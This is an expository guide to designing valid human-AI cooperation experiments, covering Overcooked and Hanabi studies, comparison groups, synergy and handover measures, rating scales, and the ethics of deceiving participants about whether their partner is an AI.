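# Designing human subject experiments that measure human-AI cooperation validly

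## What a human-AI cooperation experiment is and what it tries to measure

In a human-AI cooperation experiment, people carry out a task with an artificial partner, usually in a simple computer game and usually for pay, while researchers record how the pair performs. Computer scientists run these experiments to find out whether an agent (here, a program that chooses its own moves in a game) still does well when its partner is a person. They most often use a cooking game called Overcooked. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that over 700 papers have used it to study play with unfamiliar partners. Economists and psychologists ask whether people treat a machine as they would treat another person. In *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, March (2019) reviewed 90 economic experiments with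 computer players from five decades and concluded that people tend to act more selfishly when the other player is a computer.

The two communities measure different quantities but call both "cooperation", and much of the difficulty in designing or judging these experiments comes from this.

### A session from the participant's side

*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) describes an online Overcooked study that took about fifteen minutes. Participants found the study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for money. They completed a consent form, read a page of instructions and pressed a start button. They then spent 5 to 25 seconds in a waiting room, as if the software were looking for another player, although the partner for these participants was a trained program. They used the keyboard to steer a cook around a small kitchen, with the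 score and remaining time on the screen. They played 20 timed games, called episodes, with the same partner. A questionnaire then asked how much each player had contributed and whether the partner had been a human or an AI. Participants earned $1.50 for taking part and 3 cents for every dish they delivered, up to another $1.50.

Laboratory sessions follow much the same order, with more checks. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) seated 234 participants at computer terminals in two British universities. On-screen instructions explained the game, the payment and the partner, which for most participants was an AI chatbot. Participants had to answer every quiz question correctly before they could start. They then played seven supergames, each a series of rounds with one partner. After each round, there was an 80% chance that the supergame would continue. The session ended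 with a short survey and took less than 40 minutes, and participants earned £14.89 on average.

### Two families of task

Overcooked is a common-payoff game, meaning all players receive the same score, so the only difficulty is coordinating. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) adapted the research version from a commercial video game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks move around a grid-shaped kitchen. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps (ticks of the game's clock), transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery gives both players 20 points, whoever did the work. At each time step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still or "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. Onions and dishes are unlimited, so the score depends on how many soups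 the pair can deliver before time runs out. Carroll and colleagues ran games for 400 time steps and Zhang and colleagues for 200, which is one reason not to compare raw scores across papers.

The kitchen's layout determines what the cooks have to coordinate. In Cramped Room, they easily collide. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is more efficient than carrying them around it, but newcomers don't always notice this.

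Hanabi, the other frequently used common-payoff game, is a card game for two to five players (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, *The Hanabi Challenge*, 2019). The players work together to build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. Each player sees the others' cards but not their own, and the group shares a small stock of hints about colour or rank.

A social dilemma has a different structure. Each player gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate. The standard case is the prisoner's dilemma, which Anwar and Georgalos ran with the following payoffs in points, the participant's own first:

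| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant cooperates** | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| **Participant defects** | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does, 37 instead of 30 if the partner cooperates and 17 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 17 instead of the 30 they would have got by both cooperating.

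Repeating the game changes the incentive to defect. Suppose both players use the grim trigger strategy, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting in every later round. A player who defects first gains 7 points in that round (37 instead of 30) but loses 13 in every later round (17 instead of 30). If another round follows each round with probability δ, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating therefore earns at least as many points on average when 13δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 7, or δ ≥ 0.35. In this experiment δ was 0.8, so a purely selfish participant might cooperate throughout if she expected her partner to do so too.

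A high score in Overcooked and a cooperative choice in the prisoner's dilemma are evidence of different things. Players can't gain at their partner's expense in Overcooked, so the score doesn't show whether a person would refrain from doing so. It depends on the participant's skill at the keyboard, the agent's skill at the game, and how well their moves fit together. Only the last of these is coordination, and the score does not separate it from the other two. McDonald and Gonzalez found that pairs of humans improved steadily over 20 episodes while human-AI pairs stayed level. They think the agent could do most of the work by itself, which hid whatever the person was learning. If they are right, a pair can score well with little cooperation.

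In the prisoner's dilemma, choosing between two buttons takes no dexterity, and the choice depends on what people want and what they expect of their partner. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, the chatbot cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of supergames in every condition. People still cooperated in only 49% of rounds when they could not talk to it, compared with 84% when they could chat with it once before each supergame. Ability on either side can hardly explain that difference. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a measure captures what it is named for. An agent that people are glad to cooperate with in a dilemma may still get in their way in a shared cooking task.

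### Why agents need testing with people

An agent's scores with other agents often don't predict its scores with humans, so developers need tests with people, even though these are slow and expensive. A common way to train an agent is self-play, in which one policy (the rule that turns situations into actions) controls all the players, so the agent in effect practises with itself. Self-play has worked very well for competitive games such as chess and Go.

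Carroll and colleagues use two small examples to explain why an agent's success in competitive games need not carry over to cooperative ones. In a competitive game, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent takes the branch where it expects 3 points. If the human errs, the agent gets 7, because an opponent's mistake can only help an agent that has planned for the worst. In a common-payoff game, the agent expects the human to make the best choice and aims for a joint reward of 8. The human errs, and both receive 1, the worst outcome available. A partner's mistake lowers the reward for both players, and does so most when the agent has not allowed for it.

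Copies of one agent can also settle on conventions that no person would guess. Hanabi agents described in the same paper came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the newest card was playable. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) note in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* that one self-play method averages 24.61 of the 25 possible points in Hanabi, but that agents trained by self-play often depend on such conventions and do poorly with new teammates.

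Players' lack of skill may explain part of the shortfall with humans, but probably not all of it. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which includes an Overcooked test with 40 participants, attributes the generally lower human-AI scores to differences in how well people knew the game. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to imitate recorded human play and used it as a stand-in for a person. Self-play agents did far worse with this stand-in than with themselves, and far worse than an agent that had trained with it directly. The partner was the same in both cases, so its limitations cannot explain the gap between the self-play agents and the agent trained with it. The same pattern appeared with real people, but less strongly, which is a reason to use simulated humans to screen agents but not to replace human participants.

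Self-play can still work. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Jha and colleagues in which self-play across many different kitchens produced agents that played well with people. But in Zhang and colleagues' own foraging task, where two players must meet at the same goal, agents trained this way still performed worse when paired with an unfamiliar artificial partner. Finding out which training methods suit human partners requires experiments with humans.

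### Treatments, designs and validity

Suppose a research team has two agents that play Overcooked, agent A trained with the team's new method and agent B with an established one. The team wants to know which agent cooperates better with people on a single layout, Counter Circuit.

A and B are two treatments, meaning conditions that the researcher varies while keeping everything else the same. In a between-subjects design, each participant gets one treatment, so half would play with A and half with B. In a within-subjects design, each participant gets several, so everyone would play with both. Anwar and Georgalos used a between-subjects design, assigning each participant to one of four treatments. The Hanabi study in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used a within-subjects design, in which 94 people each played two games with another person and two with each of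 two artificial agents. Zhang and colleagues combined the two designs by having 73 people each play with six agents, in random order, but on only one of two layouts.

A within-subjects design compares each person's score with agent A to their score with agent B, so a fast player doesn't give either agent an advantage. But people learn and get tired as they play, and for those who play with B second, what they learned with A can help or hurt their score.

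A result has internal validity when the treatment caused the difference that the researchers observed. If every participant worked with partner A first and partner B second, a higher score with B might only reflect practice. Anwar and Georgalos compared AI partners with human partners under the same communication rule, a chat before every round. But they ran the two treatments at different universities, and they kept the chat window open for 120 seconds with the AI and 40 seconds between humans, to allow for the chatbot's delays. They do not expect the change of location to matter, and it may well not, but a difference between the treatments could come from the partner, the location or the chat time.

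Economists often define internal validity more narrowly. Croson (2005), in *The Method of Experimental Economics*, considers an experiment internally valid when the laboratory situation matches the assumptions of the theory being tested. By this definition, an experiment in which the same people meet repeatedly is not a valid test of a theory about one-off encounters.

External validity is whether a result holds beyond the experiment, such as on another layout, with other people, or in work that is not a game. It can conflict with internal validity. Using one layout and one set of instructions makes it easier to attribute a difference to the agents, but harder to tell how widely the difference holds.

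### Where the economists' rules came from

Experimental economics, the study of economic behaviour through controlled experiments, has argued about internal validity for decades. Its use of real incentives is the main difference between economists' experiments and psychologists', although Vernon Smith, an economist, borrowed the practice from a psychologist, Sidney Siegel. Guala, in *Experimental economics, history of*, writes that Siegel often gets the credit for first stressing real incentives. Siegel ran bargaining experiments at Pennsylvania State University in which he varied both the money at stake and what each side knew. Smith, who had been running market experiments at Purdue University since 1956, met Siegel in 1961, thought his methods much more advanced and adopted several of his ideas. Siegel died the same year. Smith developed his own account of method in seminars at Purdue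 and published it as *Experimental economics* (1976), a paper on how payment can give participants known preferences. Charles Plott began running experiments at the California Institute of Technology in the 1970s, and his collaboration with Smith led to a laboratory there and to the training of the next generations of experimenters.

Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, quotes testimony that the norm against deceiving participants grew gradually out of Smith's and Plott's early papers, partly from worries about losing control of the experiment and partly from a need to show sceptical economic theorists that these were clean tests of their theories. Gneezy thinks the profession now applies its rules too rigidly, but he also credits them with much of its replication record. In the replication projects he cites, 61% of economic experiments replicated, against 36% in psychology. This difference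 is at most suggestive, because the two fields study different effects and the comparison cannot isolate the contribution of the rules.

This tradition's approach to incentives, learning, subject pools (the populations from which researchers recruit) and deception bears directly on experiments with AI partners. In *Experimental practices in economics*, Hertwig and Ortmann (2001) list a precise script for participants to enact, repeated trials, performance-based pay and a ban on deception among the distinguishing features of an economics experiment. They argue that all four leave participants less to guess about the situation and what the experimenter wants.

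That reasoning applies to people in a virtual kitchen as much as to people in a virtual market. Some of the economists' other practices are less suitable here, because they designed their experiments to test general theories, and the team with agents A and B has no such theory to test. Croson reports that economists have paid limited attention to their participants' demographics because they hold that a theory should apply to anyone who faces the decision it describes. A team that counts soups needs to pay more attention to demographics. Someone who has played video games for years and someone who has never steered a character with a keyboard are very different partners, so A may be the better agent for one and B for the other.

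## Choosing the game, the comparison groups and the outcomes

The claim that agent A cooperates better with people than agent B could mean that people score more points with A, that they get more done with A than alone, that A is as good a partner as another person, or that A responds to its partner's actions while B just does its own work. Each claim needs a different comparison, so researchers have to choose one before they recruit anyone.

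The claim also restricts the choice of game. Testing a claim that people would give up a gain for A's sake requires a social dilemma. Overcooked suits a claim about coordination, but some layouts suit it better than others. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) separates layouts that require cooperation, such as Forced Coordination, from layouts that only allow it. Counter Circuit, the layout in the running example, only allows it, because either cook can do all the work while the other stands still.

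Switching to Forced Coordination would remove this problem, but researchers could no longer tell whether an agent ignores its partner when it can manage alone, because no agent can manage alone on that layout. This is a good reason to stay with Counter Circuit, provided the researchers also measure what each agent achieves without help.

### Comparison groups

A score from a person playing with an agent means little by itself. Each comparison group below helps rule out a different explanation for the score.

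| Who plays | What the score shows | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Person with A, person with B | Which agent gives the higher joint score | That the layout or instructions caused the difference |
| Agent with an idle partner | What the agent produces by itself | That the agent carried the pair |
| Person with an idle partner | What the person produces alone | That the person carried the pair |
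| Person with person | How well two people do at the same task | That the task or the controls kept scores low |
| Agent with agent | What the agent can do with a skilled partner | That the agent is simply bad at the game |

Human pairs are a useful reference only if they come from the same pool as the people who play with the agents. Kantack (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, describes a contest in which seven Hanabi agents each played two games with each of 21 people. The winning agent, which Kantack built, averaged 16.5 points out of 25. He compares this with an average of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website and concludes that agents still have room to improve. That may be true, but the website's players were a different group, and people who seek out Hanabi online are probably better at it than most. The 21 people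 in the contest might have averaged only 14 with each other, in which case the agent would have been a better partner for them than another person.

Games between agents are easy to run, but how far an agent's score drops with human partners varies from one agent to another. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collected published scores for Hanabi agents. The agent SAD+AUX averaged 24.0 with a copy of itself, 21.1 with other agents it had not trained with, and 9.2 with people. Other-Play, an agent trained specifically to work with unfamiliar partners, averaged 24.1, 22.5 and 15.8. Test conditions varied between publications, so small differences are not informative, but the two agents scored almost the same with artificial partners and differed by more than six points with people.

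The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes reserving tests with real participants for systems close to deployment and for setting a baseline in a new field.

### When the agent carries the pair

In this example with invented numbers, people playing with A average 120 points, or six soups at 20 points each. The researchers then run A with a partner who never moves, and A averages 110 points over several games. The person therefore adds an average of 10 points, or half a soup, per game. The researchers do the same with B and fill in the scores for the other comparison groups.

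| Who plays | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Person with agent | 120 | 100 |
| Agent with an idle partner | 110 | 40 |
| Person with an idle partner | 60 | 60 |
| Agent with a copy of itself | 200 | 160 |

People score more with A than with B, so A is the better choice if soup is all that matters. But the second row shows that the person adds little to what A scores alone, and the evidence of cooperation is stronger for B. Kulveit and colleagues look for synergy, meaning that a team achieves something neither member could achieve alone, or achieves it significantly better. One way to measure this is to subtract the better of the two solo scores from the joint score, which gives 120 − 110 = 10 for A and 100 − 60 = 40 for B.

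The bottom row helps explain A's small gain. Two copies of A reach 200 points, so far more than six soups were possible in this kitchen, but A and the person did not make them. If two copies of A had reached only 125, the kitchen would have limited the score, and a gain of 10 would have been nearly the most any partner could add.

The gain also has faults. An agent programmed to stand still until its partner moves would score nothing with an idle partner, so researchers who subtracted only the agent's solo score would credit all the pair's soups to cooperation. Subtracting the better of the two solo scores reduces this problem, but a weak agent still has more to gain from a partner than a strong one. Researchers should therefore publish the joint score and both solo scores alongside the gain. They also need to decide where the idle cook stands, because Counter Circuit is a narrow ring around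 a central counter, and a motionless cook in the wrong place blocks the agent's shortest route and lowers its solo score.

A person can contribute a lot even when the team's score gains little. In McDonald and Gonzalez's Overcooked study, the joint score stayed level over the session, but the numbers of dishes that the person and the agent delivered changed. People were taking over work that the agent would otherwise have done.

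### Four types of AI experiment

Our researchers already have their two agents, but others start from a question about people and have to decide what to use as the AI, or whether to use one at all. *A taxonomy of AI experiments* (Alekseev and Strobel, 2026) sorts the possibilities into four types. An experiment is conceptual if the AI is only a label or a description, and stylized if it uses a working AI built only for research. If the AI exists for some other purpose, the experiment is quasi-natural when people use it in a controlled environment and natural when they use it where it normally operates.

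| Type | The AI | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A label or description | Cheap, and open to almost any question | Participants never deal with an actual AI |
| Stylized | Built for the study | Close control over what the AI does | Unlike the AI that people meet elsewhere |
| Quasi-natural | A real system in a controlled setting | Realistic AI, with tasks the researchers choose | Less control over how the AI works |
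| Natural | A real system in its own setting | Results apply directly to that setting | Hard to repeat or to generalise from |

Alekseev and Strobel do not rank the types, and some of their examples show that the best one depends on what the researchers need to hold constant. In a financial market, trading algorithms can affect people's behaviour through their trades, or simply because people believe they are there. To isolate the effect of belief, Farjam and Kirchkamp told one group of traders that algorithms might be in the market, told another group nothing, and compared markets in which no algorithm traded. If algorithms had traded, they could not have separated the two effects.

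Corgnet and colleagues tested whether people work harder under social pressure from co-workers. They set up a small assembly line of three workers and in some teams replaced one worker with an algorithm as productive as the average person. Matching productivity this way required a purpose-built algorithm, because a commercial product would have come with its own speed. People in the mixed teams did less work than people in all-human teams. The algorithm's speed is unlikely to explain the difference, since it was no slower than a typical colleague.

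Researchers studying a particular product need to use the product itself. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants realistic tasks, with or without access to the language model GPT-4. Access raised the quality of the work by over 40% on tasks that suited the model, but lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points on a task that didn't. The researchers could choose both kinds of task because they controlled the setting, whereas in a natural experiment they would have had to take whatever work came in. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accepted that limit when they studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose company was introducing an AI assistant. Workers with access resolved 15% more issues per hour, a result that applies directly to that company but less certainly to others.

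A project can also combine types. Alekseev and Strobel suggest first establishing an effect with a real system in the laboratory and then building a simpler AI to find out what causes it.

By their test, an experiment with agents A and B is stylized, because nobody built the agents for use outside research. But it lacks the main advantage of stylized experiments, which is direct control over the agents' behaviour. Because A and B are trained, the researchers can't, for example, directly make A hand over twice as many onions. They can measure which agent does better with people, but to find out which behaviour makes the difference, they would need scripted agents that differ only in that behaviour.

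### What the word "team" covers

Papers on Overcooked often call a person and an agent a team, but so do studies of doctors who get advice from software and of whole hospital crews who share an AI system. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked how much these studies have in common. They screened the titles and abstracts of 419 publications and read 86 in full. Based on their abstracts, 74 of the 86 looked like core studies, meaning they had direct evidence about an identifiable arrangement of people and AI. After the full reading, 36 of those 74 no longer qualified. Some were reviews or theory, some could only help to explain a mechanism, and eight left unclear who had worked with whom. Four of 12 borderline papers turned out to be core studies.

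The vocabulary used to describe outcomes was a poor guide to whether a study involved several people working together. Terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination" appeared in 14 of 27 studies of one person with one AI, and in 20 of 23 studies in which several people worked together. Shi and colleagues contrast two experiments. In one, endoscopists reviewed videos with AI support. In the other, doctors and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive-care teams with an AI agent. Both are relevant to AI in medicine, but only the second provides direct evidence about how clinicians coordinate with each other.

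Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. This matters because advice that one person sees in private can change that person's decision, while advice that everyone sees can also change what people say to each other.

These figures don't describe the whole field, because Shi and colleagues picked papers from areas where they expected confusing comparisons. Their coders also often disagreed before a final ruling, and one pair of coders described the human arrangement the same way in only nine of 16 papers. Still, the audit is a good reason not to judge a study by its abstract or treat an Overcooked result as evidence about teams in general. When one person controls a cook alongside one agent, the result can support claims about how the two work together, but not about how a group of people would divide up work around an AI.

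### Score and contribution

Kulveit and colleagues sort possible outcomes into three groups: how well the team does the task, what the work is like for the person (trust, mental effort, what they learn), and how smoothly the partners interact. Most Overcooked papers report task performance as a score, which is objective and easy to compare between agents on the same layout but doesn't show what each partner contributed.

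The simplest remedy is to count actions separately for each player. Deliveries are easy to count, but a cook who fetches every onion and never serves a soup would get no credit. Researchers can instead count all useful actions, or measure the time each player spends idle. Biswas and colleagues object that such counts measure participation, not whether the players relied on each other. They instead count what they call constructive interdependencies. One player's action must create a condition that the other player's action needs, as when the agent puts an onion on the counter and the person picks it up. The object must end up in the finished product, here a soup. It also must not go back and forth, so the exchange doesn't count if the person returns the onion to the agent unchanged.

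They applied this measure to four existing agents, which played with students on two layouts (36 students took part, five of them in a pilot). The correlation between scores and handovers was 0.81 in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit.

The first figure is less informative than it looks because in Forced Coordination three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup, so a pair can't score without handovers. Pairs with an agent called COLE averaged 56.87 points, or 2.84 soups, and 11.37 constructive handovers, which is almost exactly the four per soup that the layout requires. The Counter Circuit result is more informative because it shows that the score on that layout was close to useless as a measure of how much the partners relied on each other. Pairs with COLE scored higher there, averaging 76.21 points, but made only 1.89 handovers, or about one for every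 two soups.

Biswas and colleagues also counted how often the agents failed to use what people offered. In Counter Circuit, the four agents left between 70% and 98% of these offers unused, compared with 37% to 41% in Forced Coordination. These percentages may overstate how often the agents ignored real offers, because any usable item on a counter counts as an offer, and a person may put down an onion just to free their hands. Counting how often partners pass items can also miss cooperation, because two cooks who each tend their own pot and keep out of each other's way are coordinating, perhaps very well, without passing anything.

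### Whether people like the partners they score well with

Researchers can also ask participants what they thought of their partner. The answers add information beyond the score only if participants don't simply like the agents they scored well with. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Hanabi.

Siu and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, an agent that follows hand-written rules. Participants didn't know which agent was which, and the researchers balanced the order. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it. Scores did not differ significantly between the two, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including those about trust and understanding. The sample was too small to show that the scores were equal, but the study did show that people can feel strongly about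 a difference between agents that the score did not detect.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, followed this up with 241 participants and eight agents, one of which played at random. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game with each was for practice. After each set, participants rated statements such as "I trust the bot to do the right thing", and the researchers added up six of the answers to get a teamwork rating. The correlation between game score and this rating was 0.35. Without the random agent, which had very low scores and ratings, it was 0.20, so differences in score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. A participant whose game score was ten points higher, out of a possible 25, would on average have rated the teamwork about two points higher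 on a scale that runs to 35. The score was therefore a minor part of what people thought about their partner, even though it also determined part of their pay.

The larger study also qualifies the earlier one. Some of the best-rated agents were learned ones, so people don't dislike learned agents as such. SmartBot and Other-Play received comparable ratings, whereas the earlier study found a clear preference for SmartBot, although Siu and colleagues present the new result as support for the earlier one. The difference in design may explain the change, because direct comparison is probably the more sensitive method. In 2021 everyone played with both agents and compared them directly, whereas in 2025 each person played with two of the eight agents, so few can have played with this particular pair.

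Participants could press a button whenever their partner made a questionable move, which gives some evidence of what they objected to, rather than low scores. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the information available to the agent showed that the card would fail. Siu and colleagues also estimate that the teamwork rating falls by nine points for each percentage-point increase in how often an agent discards a card that its information shows is playable. This estimate needs caution because every agent except the random one made this mistake in at most 0.5% of its moves when playing with other agents, so nobody observed the effect of a full percentage point. Visible blunders plausibly reduce goodwill towards an agent more than the lost points alone would suggest, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

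### Rating scales and what they measure

The total score from six home-made questions can rank agents within one study, but it is hard to compare with scores from other studies. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* introduces two standard questionnaires and tests them on 409 people in three studies: 94 Hanabi players, 182 people who checked facts with a chatbot, and 133 drivers who used Tesla's trip planner. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 items on how the partner behaved, such as whether it "made clear what it wanted to achieve". The Teaming Perception Scale has nine items on the feeling of being a team. Respondents rate each item from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

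In the Hanabi study, the average cooperativity score was 4.1 for a human partner, 3.7 for a rule-based agent and 2.4 for a learned agent, which is the order the researchers had predicted. Participants also answered the scale's items consistently. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was at least 0.90 in every sample.

The gap between the two agents shows that the scale can detect a large difference. The learned agent had trained only with the rule-based one, and agents trained with a single partner typically play badly with anyone else. It is less clear whether the scale would detect a subtle difference, such as the one that might separate A from B. The small gap between the human and the rule-based agent is harder to interpret, because participants learned after the games, but before they filled in the questionnaires, whether their partner had been human.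 Some of the gap may be a reaction to finding this out.

It is also unclear how well the scale separates cooperation from skill. In the Hanabi games, its correlation with ratings of the partner's competence ranged from 0.67 to 0.84. The researchers expected a strong correlation because an incompetent partner is rarely helpful, but one this high means an agent might get a good cooperativity score largely because it plays well. They have not yet tested whether the scores correlate with objective results such as points or errors.

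The Teaming Perception Scale items that ask people about their own contribution did not work well. In Hanabi, people rated their contribution highly whoever they played with, at 4.5 with a human, 4.7 with the rule-based agent and 4.6 with the learned agent. Their answers were also inconsistent across these items, with an alpha of 0.50 or less. Researchers who want to know what a participant contributed should count actions instead of asking.

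Willingness to play again is a simpler outcome. In the 2025 Hanabi study, participants rated which of their two agents they had preferred, on a scale from "definitely the first bot" to "definitely the second bot". The question is easy to answer and forces a comparison, but the answer has no consequences for the participant. If participants choose a partner for another paid game, they have a reason to choose carefully. Even then, their choice reflects both how pleasant the agent was and how much they expect to earn, so it can't replace a measure of coordination.

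### The choice for agents A and B

The researchers keep Counter Circuit and claim only that people coordinate better with A than with B on this layout. Participants play with the agents, and each also plays one episode next to an idle cook, which gives the researchers a solo score for every person and a rough measure of their skill with the controls. The researchers then run each agent with an idle partner and with a copy of itself, which takes only computing time. They leave out human pairs because these would require two participants for every game, and because they don't claim that A is as good as a human partner.

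The joint score is the main outcome, and the researchers decide before collecting data what would count as better coordination. If people score more with A, and the gain over the better solo score is also larger with A, the result supports the claim. If people score more with A but the gain is no larger, the researchers will say only that people score more with A, which may be because A is the stronger player. They will also count handovers and deliveries separately for person and agent to see how each pair divided the work.

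After playing with an agent, participants fill in the 14-item cooperativity scale. Those who have played with both agents also choose which one to play with again. If agent A has the higher score but agent B has the higher ratings, the researchers report both results separately instead of averaging them into one index, because the Hanabi studies give no reason to expect scores and ratings to agree. In the write-up, they call a person and an agent a pair, and state that both could see the whole kitchen and neither could overrule the other.

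## Whether participants may be deceived

Researchers who study AI partners may want participants to believe that a program is a person, that human-written advice comes from an AI, or that a mediocre model is accurate. Experimental economists forbid deceiving participants, and their main journal, *Experimental Economics*, does not consider papers that involve deception. Psychologists allow it under certain conditions. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) found no norm against it in human-computer interaction, the field that produces many studies of people working with AI.

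### Lying and leaving things out

Deception by commission means telling participants something false, and deception by omission means leaving something out. Economists and psychologists mostly agree that commission is deception and that some omission is unavoidable, because participants who know the hypothesis may act on it. University review boards make a similar distinction. In Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception*, giving people a quiz without mentioning that the study is about background noise is only incomplete disclosure, but using a confederate, who poses as a participant while following the researcher's plan, is deception.

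But people can be misled without hearing anything false. Gneezy gives the example of a 58-year-old man who tells a stranger that his age is closer to 50 than to 40. This is true, but the stranger will probably conclude that he is in his late 40s. Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) point out in *The Costs of Deception* that participants fill gaps in the instructions with default assumptions, for instance that the other players are the other people in the room. In McDonald and Gonzalez's Overcooked study, participants played with a program, but the waiting room gave them reason to assume that another person was about to join.

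In a survey that Gneezy draws on, Charness, Samek and van de Ven asked experimental economists to rate seven practices from 1 (not at all deceptive) to 7 (extremely deceptive). About 680 researchers rated each practice, as did 445 students from the participant lists of three university laboratories.

| Practice | Researchers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Not revealing that some players are confederates or scripted computers | 5.3 | 4.2 |
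| Relying on participants to misread the instructions | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Announcing extra rounds after the supposed last one | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Reporting the average of an unrepresentative sample | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Not telling people that they are in an experiment | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Promising random partners but drawing them from a subgroup | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Using participants' answers in a way not revealed to them | 3.2 | 3.7 |

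Researchers gave their worst rating to the practice closest to an experiment with an undisclosed AI partner. In the version they read, the practice involved no false statement, so a team can't assume that reviewers will accept a hidden AI because the instructions never called it human. Students were more tolerant of the practice, even though they were told outright that participants were led to believe they were playing with another participant.

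Economists also disagree more about deception than their journals' policies suggest. When asked whether deceiving participants is unethical, 20% chose "very unethical" and 6% "not unethical at all". If a research question was important and there was no other good way to answer it, over 40% gave most of the practices they rated one of the top two ratings for appropriateness, but only about 20% did so for confederates and misleading wording.

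### The case for a ban

Vernon Smith, who did much to establish the ban, later wrote that his real reason was that deception is immoral. Gneezy distinguishes a narrow version of this view, which only requires researchers to pay what they promised, from a broad one, which forbids all lying. Suppose researchers promise participants $10 if a coin lands heads, never toss it, and tell everyone it landed heads. This violates only the broad version, because everyone still gets $10.

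The practical argument against deception is that payment can give participants known preferences only if they believe the instructions. In a dictator game, one person decides how much of a sum, say $10, to give to an anonymous stranger. A participant who doubts that the stranger exists can keep the money without being selfish, and the researchers can't tell this participant from one who believed them and was greedy.

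In a study about AI, participants who doubt what they were told about their partner can behave as if they were in the other condition. Suppose people cooperate in 80% of rounds with a partner they believe to be human and in 60% with one they believe to be a machine. If 30% of those with a human partner suspect a machine, the group's cooperation rate falls to 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74%, and the measured difference shrinks from 20 points to 14. This can happen even if the researchers told the truth, because other researchers' lies may have made participants suspicious.

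Hersch (2015), in *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception*, considers this third argument the most convincing and calls it the "argument from public bads". Researchers who deceive participants get the whole benefit, while everyone who later recruits the same people shares the harm. Tim Cason, a former editor of *Experimental Economics*, used to say half-jokingly that he might publish a paper that used deception but would reject any later paper from the same laboratory.

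### The case for allowing it

Psychologists reply that some questions can't be studied without deception. If researchers want to know whether people will harm a stranger, it is better to fake the harm than to let someone get hurt. People who know that a study is about conformity may also deliberately avoid conforming. In AI research, telling one group that their partner is a person and another that it is a computer, when both play with the same program, isolates the effect of the label because the partner's play stays the same. The next section describes truthful ways to approach this last question, but they take more work or more participants.

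Psychologists also have rules to limit the harm. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a 1964 experiment in which researchers injected people with a drug that briefly stopped their breathing, and many thought they were dying. It attributes the profession's rules on deception to the reaction to such studies, above all Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. The American Psychological Association now allows deception only if the study has significant value and no effective honest alternative is feasible. Researchers must also explain the deception to participants afterwards, which is called debriefing, and let them withdraw their data.

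Pretending that a cook in a computer game is human is far less harmful than stopping someone's breathing. *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research* reports an experiment in which false task instructions and false feedback did not worsen participants' mood or their trust in researchers, but unprofessional behaviour by the researcher did. Economists also make exceptions for some deceptive studies, such as audits of discrimination in which researchers send people to car dealers to pose as buyers, even though this deceives the salespeople and wastes their time.

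Debriefing is the weakest part of this defence when studies run online, as most Overcooked evaluations do. A participant who closes the browser halfway through has been deceived and may never find out. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* (Hilbig and Thielmann, 2021) started from 770 studies of prosocial behaviour, 266 of which had deceived participants, and examined 42 that had done so online. Hilbig and Thielmann asked the researchers for details missing from the articles, and just over half of those contacted replied. The review found no study that had made sure dropouts were debriefed, or that had specific safeguards for letting people withdraw their data after learning of the deception. Researchers could debrief dropouts by, for instance, using the recruitment platform to message everyone who started the study.

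### What deception does to later experiments

Ortmann and Hertwig reviewed the psychological literature on whether deceived people carry their suspicion into other studies, and their review supports part of the economists' case. Suspicion became more common as deception did. In conformity experiments, about 10% of participants reported being suspicious until the mid-1960s, and between 40% and 60% did from 1967 to 1973. The share of studies using deception in the leading social psychology journal rose from 16% in 1961 to 47% in 1971. Participants often hide what they know, so the true level of suspicion may have been higher still. In experiments where a confederate secretly told participants about the study beforehand, about 30% to 80% later denied having heard anything.

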